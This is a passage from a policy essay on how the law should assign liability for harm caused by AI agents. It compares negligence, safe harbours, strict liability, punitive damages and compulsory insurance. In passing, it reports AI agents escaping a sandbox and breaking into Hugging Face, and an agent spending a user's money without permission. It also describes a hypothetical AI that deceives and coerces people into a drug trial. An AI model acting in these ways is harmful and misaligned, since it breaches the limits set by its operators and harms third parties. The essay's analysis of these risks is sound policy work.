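| A defective household robot injures an infant | Yes, including for medically recognised psychological harm |
| A defective agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes, because it covers private data |
| An agent empties the florist's account | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No, because the victim is a company |

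The directive also mainly covers manufacturers, importers and other suppliers, so an accounting firm that merely used an agent would not normally be liable under it.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims sue careless operators. It would have kept fault as the basis of liability but made it easier to prove that the fault had caused the harm. If a victim showed that an operator had broken a relevant duty of care, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach had caused the AI's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims whose losses fall outside the Product Liability Directive therefore have to rely mostly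 on national law.

### Proving fault when the operator has the records

The biggest practical weakness of the fault-based view is that negligence is hard to prove. The florist has to show what a careful firm would have done differently and that this would probably have saved the money, but can't see the agent's test results, the monitoring logs or the settings that gave it access.

A court can order the firm to hand over its records, but the florist would need lawyers and technical experts to make sense of them, and their fees could come to more than the £40,000. Even a public authority may struggle, as California's attorney general says he has with his subpoenas to OpenAI.

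Anat Lior, whose employer analogy supports parity, thinks courts can find fault without looking inside the system. Lior told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from the circumstances alone. In 1863 an English court made the same kind of inference in the case of a man hit by a barrel of flour that had fallen from a merchant's upper window. The man could not show what had gone wrong inside the building, but the court held that a barrel doesn't normally fall out of a warehouse unless someone has been careless, so the merchant had to show otherwise.

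Juries may reason the same way about agents. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected behavior as evidence of inadequate safeguards. More incidents would make it easier to argue that the next one was foreseeable, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

Whether an accident suggests carelessness depends on how often careful operators have the same accident. Suppose that 90 out of 100 firms are careful and that each firm's agent makes a million payments. A careful firm's agent makes one payment from the wrong account, and a careless firm's agent makes five. The 90 careful firms then produce 90 wrong payments, and the ten careless ones produce 50. Only 36% of the errors come from careless firms, so an error alone doesn't show that the firm was probably careless. If each careless firm's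 agent instead makes 20 wrong payments, the share rises to 69%, and it is much more reasonable to infer carelessness from an error.

Lior's example works because a well-made driverless car should almost never run a red light. The inference of fault is weaker for mistakes that well-made agents also make. As Herbosch points out, it may be unclear whether harm came from poor development or from the imperfections of a system that otherwise performs well.

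A victim who proves negligence may still be unable to show that better precautions would have prevented the loss. Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from American medical cases, in which a patient can claim for a lost chance of recovery. If better monitoring would have had a 30% chance of stopping the payment, the florist would receive 30% of the loss, or £12,000. Under the ordinary rule, the florist would get nothing, because the monitoring would probably have failed.

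The law could also keep fault as the test but make the operator prove that it took care. English law already does this when a customer's goods disappear from a warehouse. The warehouse company has to show that it looked after them properly, since it is much better placed to know what happened. A similar rule for agents would give operators a good reason to keep records and would remove much of the unfairness of asking victims to prove what they can't see.

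It would not help the florist, because these accountants could prove they were careful. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne likewise questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. Defenders of the fault-based view can answer that careful drivers sometimes hurt people too, and that the law usually leaves those losses with the victims. But a firm can run thousands of agents at once, so even a very low rate of unavoidable errors could leave many people in the florist's position.

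## The case for lighter liability to protect innovation

Unlike defenders of fault-based liability, advocates of lighter liability would sometimes protect even a careless company. They fear that lawsuits will otherwise stop companies from building and using agents that would do more good than harm.

### Benefits the company can't charge for

A company that introduces a new technology usually keeps only part of the value it creates. Rivals copy the idea, customers pay less than the product is worth to them, and other firms learn from the company's mistakes. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948. If the law makes such a company pay for all the harm its technology causes while it keeps only a fraction of the benefit, it may abandon a technology that would have left society better off.

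The earlier example compared a firm's staff with an agent that was cheaper to run but did more harm. Suppose the agent also brings £20,000 a year in benefits to people who pay the firm nothing, such as businesses that copy its methods.

| | Staff | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of doing the work | £100,000 | £90,000 |
| Expected harm to others | £20,000 | £40,000 |
| Benefit to the public that the firm can't charge for | £0 | £20,000 |
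| Total cost to everyone, less that benefit | £120,000 | £110,000 |
| Cost to the firm under equal liability | £120,000 | £130,000 |
| Cost to the firm if it pays for a quarter of the agent's harm | £120,000 | £100,000 |

Society would now be £10,000 better off if the firm used the agent instead of its staff, but under equal liability the firm still keeps them. If the firm has to pay for only a quarter of the harm the agent causes, it switches to the agent, and the victims bear the rest.

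The argument depends on the size of a benefit that is very hard to measure. If the public gained only £5,000, the agent would be worse than the staff, and lighter liability would lead the firm to the wrong choice. People also create benefits they can't charge for. A surgeon who invents a better technique helps patients in every hospital that copies it, but is still liable for harm from a careless operation. So advocates of lighter liability need to show that agents bring unusually large benefits of this kind, or that liability is unusually likely to deter their use.

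### Small firms, foreign rivals and unsettled standards

Liability may deter small firms more than large ones. A large AI company can survive a £10 million judgment that would bankrupt a start-up, and insurers may charge the start-up a lot because they have few past claims to estimate the risk from. But victims get nothing from a firm that can't pay, so its small size is an equally good reason to make it buy insurance. Regulation can also burden small firms. When OpenAI supported California's AI safety law in August, Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought this might help the company by hindering competitors.

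Foreign competition is a more common theme in Washington. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by AI investors, argues that a patchwork of state regulations will "slow us in the race against China", according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*. American caution can also push companies toward Chinese models, as it did after the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack code, so it used a Chinese model. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, concludes that the United States needs more capable open models, which users can download and run themselves. Liability could discourage companies from releasing them, since a developer can't monitor or recall a model once thousands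 of people have copied it.

However, liability doesn't necessarily favour foreign companies. A Chinese company whose agent empties a British florist's account can face a claim under British law, just as a British company can. The British company is at a disadvantage when its foreign rival has no assets that a British court can reach, or when the two compete in a country with looser rules.

Companies also complain that they don't know what the law expects of them, because laboratories are still working out how to contain and monitor agents. A developer that can't predict the standard of care may spend too much on precautions or keep a useful product off the market. This uncertainty is a good reason to publish clear standards, but it does less to justify excusing companies that ignore well-understood precautions, such as running the monitoring software they already have.

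Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits may also discourage disclosure. If Anthropic had expected to be sued over every intrusion it announced, it might not have searched its records for them. Bailey points out that frontier AI laws in California, Illinois and New York would not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion, so the public depended on the companies to disclose it voluntarily.

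Lawmakers can waive penalties for companies that report harm without taking away victims' right to sue. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional breach of flying rules to a NASA-run system can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but anyone they injured can still sue them. A similar rule could spare Anthropic a fine if it reported an intrusion, while leaving the victim's claim intact.

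### The proposals and their progress

Some advocates want a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from civil claims over errors their AI makes when licensed professionals use it to serve clients, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025). In return, developers would have to publish information including a "model card", a technical description of the system, according to VentureBeat. The professional would remain liable for careless work, so the florist could still sue the accountants.

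Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, at least $1 billion in property damage, or harm involving weapons such as chemical or biological ones. A developer would have qualified by publishing a safety protocol and a transparency report, unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so a developer that published both and was only careless would have owed nothing. According to BillTrack50 (2026), the protected harms include those from AI actions that would be crimes if a person did them. The bill is therefore close to the opposite of holding AI companies liable as people and their employers are, though the Hugging Face intrusion was far too small to count as a critical harm.

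In April 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would limit liability for catastrophic AI harm. It argued that the bill would help businesses of all sizes get the technology and would avoid a patchwork of state rules (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026). Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Fortune, 2026). Illinois later enacted a different law, which requires outside safety audits. Both companies had endorsed that law (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026).

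Other advocates want federal law to pre-empt, or override, state law. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state laws that regulate AI development or penalise developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. It also proposed "sandboxes", where companies can try out AI under relaxed rules, and opposed a new federal AI regulator, according to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026).

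Pre-emption can leave ordinary liability untouched. The White House would let states keep enforcing general laws against AI companies, including consumer protection and fraud laws. It would protect developers from liability for harm caused by somebody else's misuse, but nobody misused OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face. Nathan Leamer, who runs Leading the Future's advocacy arm, argues for pre-emption by saying that companies should be able to move fast and deal with problems in court afterwards, BusinessGhana reports. That approach requires that victims can win in court, which a safe harbour would make harder.

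A third request is for the law to recognise voluntary frameworks. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), an August letter from OpenAI's Chris Lehane to California's governor, asked the state to treat companies that had joined such frameworks as complying with its rules. The Illinois bill contained a similar provision for developers that agreed to follow European Union safety requirements or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

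Opponents object that a company can leave a voluntary framework or help write it. In September 2026, Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked for binding standards and independent audits.

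| Proposal | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Protect developers of tools that licensed professionals use | In a Senate committee since June 2025 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Protect developers from claims over very large harms | Returned to the state senate's Assignments Committee in May |
| Ban on state AI rules | Stop states from enforcing many AI laws for five years | Left out of the July 2025 tax bill; a later attempt to limit state laws through the defence bill also failed |
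| White House framework | Pre-empt most state AI laws and limit developers' liability for misuse | A recommendation to Congress |
| FRONTIER Act | In its original form, stop states adding certain duties for developers | Not passed; a November revision would keep stronger state laws |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Pre-empt state laws on the most advanced AI | Leaked in October; Anthropic has promised to revise it |

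Proposals in Congress to pre-empt state AI laws have become more limited during 2026. A June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would have frozen state AI laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The version introduced in July was narrower and preserved generally applicable law. Representative Lori Trahan's November revision would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

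Some negotiators have tried to combine pre-emption with stricter duties. A Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws but given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic's draft offered less in exchange for pre-emption. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises it for replacing state laws with audits by evaluators who could certify themselves. Hashim and colleagues report that by December 4 there were three serious federal bills on frontier AI, none of which would pre-empt stronger state laws. Unpassed federal bills will lapse in January, when Democrats take control of the House.

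### What happened to innovation in other industries

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared what large American manufacturers paid for product liability insurance in the 1980s with their research intensity, the share of sales spent on research and development. Higher liability costs went with less research only when those costs were very high, and with more research when they were low or moderate. At the average level of liability, research intensity was 15% higher than it would otherwise have been.

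The explanation is that liability makes new products more expensive to sell but also gives companies a reason to invent safer ones. The study compared different companies over the same period, so they may have differed in ways other than liability. A maker of dangerous machinery, for example, might pay more for insurance and need more research anyway. For AI agents, the level at which liability starts to reduce research matters most, and nobody yet knows what that level is.

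Two studies of medical devices by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo show that liability's effect on innovation depends heavily on who has to pay. In the earlier one, published in 2017, they studied American states that had reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that medical-device patenting fell significantly after those reforms. Doctors who faced less liability apparently had less reason to buy devices that prevent injuries, which gave inventors less reason to develop them.

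The operator of an agent is in a similar position to a doctor who uses a device. If accounting firms had to pay when their agents emptied the wrong account, they would want agents that check before moving money, and developers would compete to supply them. But patents don't measure how much good an invention does. The study also followed a change in an existing professional liability system, whereas courts are still deciding the rules for AI.

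The 2019 study provides the best evidence for lighter liability. Chemical companies such as DuPont supplied polymers and silicone to the makers of medical implants. After serious problems with jaw and breast implants, a leading maker of each went bankrupt, and patients sued the suppliers instead. Suppliers then began to leave the whole implant market, even for devices that had caused no trouble.

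Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose own failures might have discouraged inventors. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. It also fell relative to patenting by foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. The suppliers' polymer patenting showed no significant fall, because implants were only a small part of their business. Galasso and Luo estimated that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, though they did not subtract any benefit from safer products.

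In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they had played no part in designing or making the medical implants, but implant manufacturers stayed liable. Implant patenting began to recover four or five years later, although the paper presents this as an illustration, not a precise measure of the exemption's effect.

Galasso and Luo suggest that something similar could happen in AI, where harms are hard to predict and many innovators are small enough to go bankrupt. If a model's developer faced a claim every time a medical start-up using the model failed, it might stop supplying the medical sector. This supports exempting developers that only supply a general-purpose model to others. But a developer's training can shape almost everything an agent does, whereas DuPont didn't decide how a jaw implant would work. The exemption also wouldn't have covered OpenAI in July, when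 it was running its own agents.

The same economists, Galasso and Luo, later found in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* that leading medical-device firms introduced fewer new products when they were sued, as did other firms selling the same kind of device. The decline didn't spread to other kinds of device, and the firms didn't patent less. Litigation may therefore delay or redirect products without stopping research.

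Small aircraft are a more dramatic example, but the evidence about the cause is weaker. American manufacturers shipped nearly 18,000 general-aviation aircraft (those other than airliners and military planes) in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making its piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed liability costs. In 1994 Congress barred most claims against manufacturers over small aircraft or parts more than 18 years old. Cessna then started making piston-engined planes again, and the industry shipped about 2,800 aircraft in 2000.

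Shipments had also fallen because of recessions, fuel prices, tax changes and a large supply of used planes, and the recovery coincided with an economic boom. The figures alone can't separate these causes from the change in liability. The law also addressed claims that arise long after a sale, because a plane can fly for decades. AI developers don't have that problem, since companies often replace a model within a year or two.

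The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used the 18-year limit to study safety. They found that a plane became less likely to have an accident once its manufacturer was no longer liable, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. The florist can't prevent harm by taking more care in this way, because the florist has no control over the accountants' agent.

Lawmakers can protect an industry and still compensate victims, as Congress did with vaccines. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over alleged brain damage helped push the American price of a dose of whooping cough vaccine from under a dollar to more than $11, and some makers left the market. Congress created a compensation scheme in 1986. People with certain vaccine injuries must first claim from a fund, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A tax on each dose, 75 cents for every disease it covers,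 pays for the fund.

The economist Amy Finkelstein studied three policies meant to increase the use of existing vaccines, including this scheme. Together they led to a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines, according to the summary by Galasso and Luo. The other two policies increased demand directly, so the result doesn't show how much of the increase came from the protection from lawsuits. Copying the scheme for AI would also be difficult. The government recommends particular vaccines and can list their known injuries, while an AI agent might cause very different kinds of harm, such as emptying an account or deleting a hospital's records.

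### Section 230 and the early internet

Advocates of protecting AI companies often cite Section 230 of America's Communications Decency Act. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's allegedly defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. After the ruling, websites seemed to face more liability if they tried to remove harmful material. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which bars treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provides.

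Supporters of Section 230 say the law made the modern internet possible. They argue that a website with millions of posts could not have checked each one for defamation, and that a start-up could not have survived the lawsuits. The legal scholar Jeff Kosseff titled his book about the law *The Twenty-Six Words That Created the Internet*.

Critics think courts stretched Section 230's protection so far that companies lost a reason to prevent harm they knew about. Matthew Herrick sued the dating app Grindr after an ex-boyfriend used fake profiles to send more than a thousand men to Herrick's home and workplace. Herrick alleged that Grindr had ignored repeated complaints. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case, largely because of Section 230. The law has proved hard to change. Congress made its one major exception in 2018, for sex trafficking, and a draft bill that Senator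 Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would repeal the whole section, according to Alston & Bird (2026).

Neither reading is easy to test, because the United States also had abundant investors, leading universities and a huge domestic market, so its internet companies might have flourished with less protection. Section 230, even if it was a success, protects a service from liability only for what another person says, and that person remains liable. It is a reasonable model for protecting a developer when a criminal misuses its AI, but when an agent empties the florist's account on its own initiative, there is no other wrongdoer to sue.

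### Paying for innovation in other ways

Lighter liability weakens the incentive to make agents safer. Suppose a monitoring system costs £8,000 a year and would cut the agent's expected harm from £40,000 to £20,000. A firm that pays for all the harm would buy the system because it would save £20,000 in claims, but a firm that pays for only a quarter would save £5,000 and wouldn't buy it.

Inventing a precaution is also innovation. *Managing medical device liability through innovation* (2023) gives the examples of child-resistant caps on medicine bottles and syringes whose needles retract after use. The equivalents for agents include test environments they can't escape and better monitoring. A rule that encourages companies to build more agents but invent fewer precautions might leave the public with less of the progress it wants.

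A subsidy could encourage useful agents without this drawback. If the government paid the firm £20,000 for the agent's benefit to the public and held it liable for all the harm, the agent would cost the firm £110,000, compared with £120,000 for staff. The firm would choose the agent and compensate the victims, and the monitoring system would still be worth buying.

Lighter liability also saves operators more money when their agents do more harm, even if those agents are no more useful. Under the quarter rule, an operator saves £30,000 if its agent does £40,000 of harm, but only £3,000 if an equally useful agent does £4,000 of harm. A subsidy can instead depend on the agent's benefit. Governments would struggle to measure that benefit and might give money to companies that didn't need it, but they would also have to estimate the benefit to decide how much liability to remove.

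Opponents also consider it unfair to make victims finance innovation. A government that needs somebody's land for a railway normally pays for it, even though the former owner can ride the trains. By the same reasoning, cheaper bookkeeping for everyone doesn't justify making one florist bear a £40,000 loss. Advocates can reply that victims already bear the losses that careful drivers cause. But careless drivers have to pay, so the comparison doesn't justify excusing carelessness.

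A compensation fund like the one for vaccine injuries could spread the losses that agents cause. If one in every 10,000 clients of accounting agents lost £40,000 each year, an annual charge of £4 per client would cover the compensation. But a flat charge would give firms no reason to supervise their agents, so it would have to rise for firms whose agents repeatedly caused losses.

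## The case for holding AI operators to a stricter standard than people

Under the parity rule, if a household robot injures a child in an accident that no careful person could have avoided, its operator owes nothing. Advocates of a stricter standard would make the operator pay, because they think rules designed for people are too lenient on companies whose agents can do harm in ways people can't.

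### How agents differ from employees

Copies of an agent share the same flaws, so unlike people, they can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose an accounting company has 1,000 bookkeepers, each with a one-in-1,000 chance in any year of emptying the wrong client's account. On average, one client a year loses £40,000, which the company can afford to repay. Now suppose the company instead runs 1,000 copies of an agent, with a one-in-1,000 chance in any year that an update makes them all empty the wrong account. The average loss is still £40,000 a year, but clients lose £40 million all at once. If the company has only £5 million, it can't repay the other £35 million. It also has less reason to look for the flaw, because it can lose no more than £5 million, which averages only £5,000 a year.

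Agents can also act faster than people can intervene. The attack on Hugging Face ended days before OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible. But a court could find an operator careless for failing to slow its agent down or make it ask permission. Speed therefore justifies a stricter rule only where such precautions would not work.

Fear of dismissal or prison doesn't restrain an AI agent, so its operator has to restrain it, and the available methods are unreliable. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built safeguards against such purchases. Haykel concludes that agents may do harm even when their designers weren't grossly careless. Victims of such harm could find it hard to prove negligence.

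### Abnormally dangerous activities

The law already makes people pay for some accidents they took every care to avoid. In the 1860s an English mill owner had a reservoir built, and the water burst through old mine workings and flooded a neighbour's mine. He had to pay even though he hadn't been careless. English courts have since kept this rule narrow, and it doesn't cover personal injury. American courts developed it into a broader doctrine of strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" or "ultrahazardous" activities. The standard examples are blasting and storing explosives.

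An influential 1977 summary of American law lists six factors for courts to weigh. These factors fit some uses of AI much better than others.

| Factor | Testing hacking agents without their usual safeguards | Using an accounting agent |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Strong case after the 2026 intrusions | Weak for a well-tested agent |
| Harm likely to be great | Possible, if agents reach a hospital or power grid | Usually limited to clients' money |
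| Reasonable care can't remove the risk | Disputed | Weak, since the agent could ask before paying |
| Activity not in common use | Strong, since few companies do it | Weak, and getting weaker |
| Unsuitable location | Arguable if the test has a link to the internet | Weak |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Disputed, since tests can also reveal dangers | Weak |

A newer version from 2010 reduces the test to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, an American law professor, explains that the judge, not the jury, decides whether an activity qualifies.

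Weil, the best-known advocate of strict liability for frontier AI (the most advanced models), argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that negligence cases examine too few of a company's decisions. If a driver hits someone with an SUV, the court considers whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk. Similarly, a court would check whether an AI company had run the usual tests, but probably not whether it should have trained the model at all. Under strict liability, the company would pay for harm even if it had been careful, so it would have a reason to consider whether to train the model and perhaps wait for better safety methods.

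The Hugging Face intrusion is a concrete example for this argument. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, Tech Policy Press, July 29, 2026) compares advanced AI with blasting and nuclear waste, because some risk to computer systems remains whatever precautions a company takes. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, would let victims claim the full amount from either the company hosting the model or the one using it. Under this proposal, courts would no longer have to study cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care requires.

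But Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to activities that threaten injury or property damage, not financial loss or data theft. That limit would exclude the florist and probably Hugging Face, unless courts or legislators extended the doctrine.

The common-use requirement is another obstacle. Driving kills many people, but careful drivers don't have to pay for every accident, partly because nearly everyone drives or rides in cars. Supporters can reply that only a handful of companies train frontier models. But American courts have generally not applied the doctrine to power lines, which only utilities run, because electricity reaches almost every home, and a court could reason the same way about AI.

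A company could also argue that strict liability should not apply because care would have prevented the harm. In 1990 a federal appeals court considered a toxic chemical leak from a rail tank car near Chicago that cost nearly $1 million to clean up. The court refused to hold the manufacturer that shipped the chemical strictly liable, because someone's carelessness had caused the leak and negligence law could deal with carelessness. OpenAI could make the same argument, but it would have to say that better care would have stopped its agents, which would help anyone suing it for negligence.

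Legislators could avoid these disputes by writing the rule themselves. Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The Illinois bill would have done nearly the opposite by protecting developers from claims over such harm. The institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when a few laboratories hold the evidence, and that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller firms that can't test or fix the model.

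Ramakrishnan prefers to improve negligence law, which can take more account of a risky activity's benefits to the public. If a model did something closely resembling a crime or a deliberate wrong, he would let a jury decide the case without further proof of carelessness. He would also widen the duty of care to cover financial losses from such behaviour. This could help the florist more than the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities would, since spending another client's money closely resembles theft.

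### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability can't deter a disaster so large that nobody can collect the damages. A company whose AI killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had compensated their families, and after human extinction no lawsuit would be possible. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of such a disaster when a smaller accident reveals it. Courts would do this by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation.

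In Weil's example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. Some fall ill and sue. The company compensates them for their illness and also pays for the risk that a system that deceives people could have done something far worse.

In the basic calculation, punitive damages equal the expected uninsurable loss divided by the chance of a smaller accident. Suppose a company releases a system with a one-in-a-million risk of causing a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $1 million. The system also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident that the company could pay for. If that accident happens, the company owes punitive damages of $1 million divided by one thousandth, or $1 billion. A one-in-a-thousand chance of paying $1 billion costs the company $1 million on average, the same as the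 expected loss from the disaster.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the full formula, which also covers systems that could cause several kinds of accident:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- S is the punitive damages for one victim.
- N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate.
- CP is that victim's ordinary compensation.
- CT is all the compensable harm that the company's conduct was expected to cause.
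- EP is how strongly preventing this victim's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of disaster. If halving the injuries would halve the risk, EP is 1. If it would cut the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that figure across all the compensable harm.

With only one kind of accident, EP equals EA, and CT is the victim's compensation multiplied by the chance of the accident. The formula then reduces to N divided by that chance, as in the $1 billion example.

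Suppose the same system could have two kinds of accident, equally costly and each with a one-in-a-thousand chance. EP is 1 for an accident in which it deceives people and 0.2 for one in which it misreads a number. The formula gives $833 million for the deception and $167 million for the misread number. A company would therefore have much more reason to prevent deception, which is more closely related to the disaster.

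Weil suggests that courts could estimate CT from the harm a system has actually done. This would defeat the purpose when accidents are rare. In the example with one kind of accident, the actual harm would equal the victim's compensation, so the company would pay only $1 million. It would expect to pay that once in a thousand times, so its average cost would be $1,000 for a risk worth $1 million. Courts would instead have to estimate how likely the accident had looked beforehand.

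American law would also have to change. According to Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and there is no precedent for basing them on risks that never materialised. The US Constitution also limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. The nearest support is a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm, but that defendant had acted in bad faith. Weil thinks legislators are more likely than courts to adopt the proposal.

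### Estimating disasters that did not happen

A jury would have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that nobody has seen. If it thought the risk in the example was one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the damages would rise from $1 billion to $10 billion, and if it thought the risk was one in ten million, they would fall to $100 million. Experts disagree about AI risk by at least this much.

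Weil proposes that evaluators identify the ways a model could cause a disaster, then estimate whether it is capable of each and how likely it is to act that way. The jury would judge the risk from what the company knew or should have known when it trained or released the model. Weil said on AXRP that juries needn't be accurate as long as their estimates aren't consistently too high or too low, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average. Weil (2024) adds in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that every policy on AI risk depends on a similar estimate.

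That is true of a regulator deciding whether to approve a model, but a regulator can revise its estimate as evidence arrives. Nobody can check whether juries' estimates of disasters that have never happened are consistently too high or too low. A few enormous awards might also frighten companies more than the average award would justify, or a few small ones might reassure them too much.

The proposal could also encourage companies to prevent the accidents that reveal a risk of disaster without making the disaster any less likely. A developer might train its model not to deceive people in drug trials but leave it so that it would still deceive people in situations nobody had tested. Weil acknowledges this danger and therefore wants the formula to give heavy weight to EP, but EP may be as hard to estimate as the disaster itself.

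### Compulsory insurance

Punitive damages can bankrupt a company too. Weil mentions a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the deaths of eight billion people would count as a loss of $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million risk of that loss would count as $80 billion. If the chance of a revealing accident were one in a thousand, the formula would set punitive damages at $80 trillion, far more than any company is worth.

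The method therefore works only if smaller accidents are much more common than disasters. According to Weil, if there are 1,000 smaller accidents for every disaster, punitive damages can address losses up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. If there are only ten, the limit is ten times that amount. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, which would put the limits at $10 trillion and $100 billion.

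Most countries require car insurance because many drivers could not pay for a serious crash. Weil would similarly require AI companies to carry cover that increases with their models' dangerous capabilities. A company would need one policy before training, based on the model's expected capabilities, and another before release, based on test results. If no insurer would sell it an affordable policy, the company could not go ahead. The insurer would bear losses that the company couldn't pay, so it would have a reason to examine the model and charge more for a dangerous one.

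Insurance can also weaken the incentive to take care, since the insurer pays for the accident. That matters less if premiums rise with the risk, but insurers have few past AI accidents on which to base premiums.

Nuclear power offers a model. The Price-Anderson Act, an American law of 1957, requires reactor operators to buy private insurance and, after a very large accident, to all contribute to a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together now provide roughly $16 billion, and the Act caps the industry's liability at about that amount. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar scheme for frontier AI. Developers alone would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, and they would have to insure against that liability. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and press for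 stricter regulation.

Weil objects to a cap on liability because a cap makes sense only if the main aim is to compensate victims. A developer that already faced the maximum for one disaster would have no financial reason to prevent one ten times as large. A rule that made only developers liable would, like the draft SAFE AI Act, give operators less reason to be careful.

Another proposal, which Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls shared residual liability, would make AI companies pay part of the cost of one another's catastrophes. Each would then benefit from sharing safety methods with its rivals. But careful companies would have to pay for harm caused by reckless ones, and the whole industry could still be too small to pay for the worst disasters.

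In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge companies according to their risk. Trout argues that punitive damages give companies a vague signal and that suitable warning accidents may be hard to find. Government premiums would show companies more directly which risks to reduce and lead to fewer lawsuits. The government would still have to estimate the chance of disaster, but it could do so before any harm occurred, and one body could apply the same method to every company.

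Nobody can insure against human extinction. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that insurance could still help, because precautions against lesser catastrophes should also reduce the risk of extinction. This depends on lesser catastrophes and extinction having similar causes. Better containment might prevent both a costly hack and a permanent loss of control, but insurers would have little reason to pay for a precaution that worked only against extinction.

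### The lawsuit to halt frontier AI

If no company or insurer could pay for a disaster, a court might instead stop the activity that risks it. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in a California court, seeking an order to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

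Like California's attorney general in the suit against OpenAI, the groups rely on the state's unfair competition law and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. They object to five practices, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports:

- making AI systems that improve themselves
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
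- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

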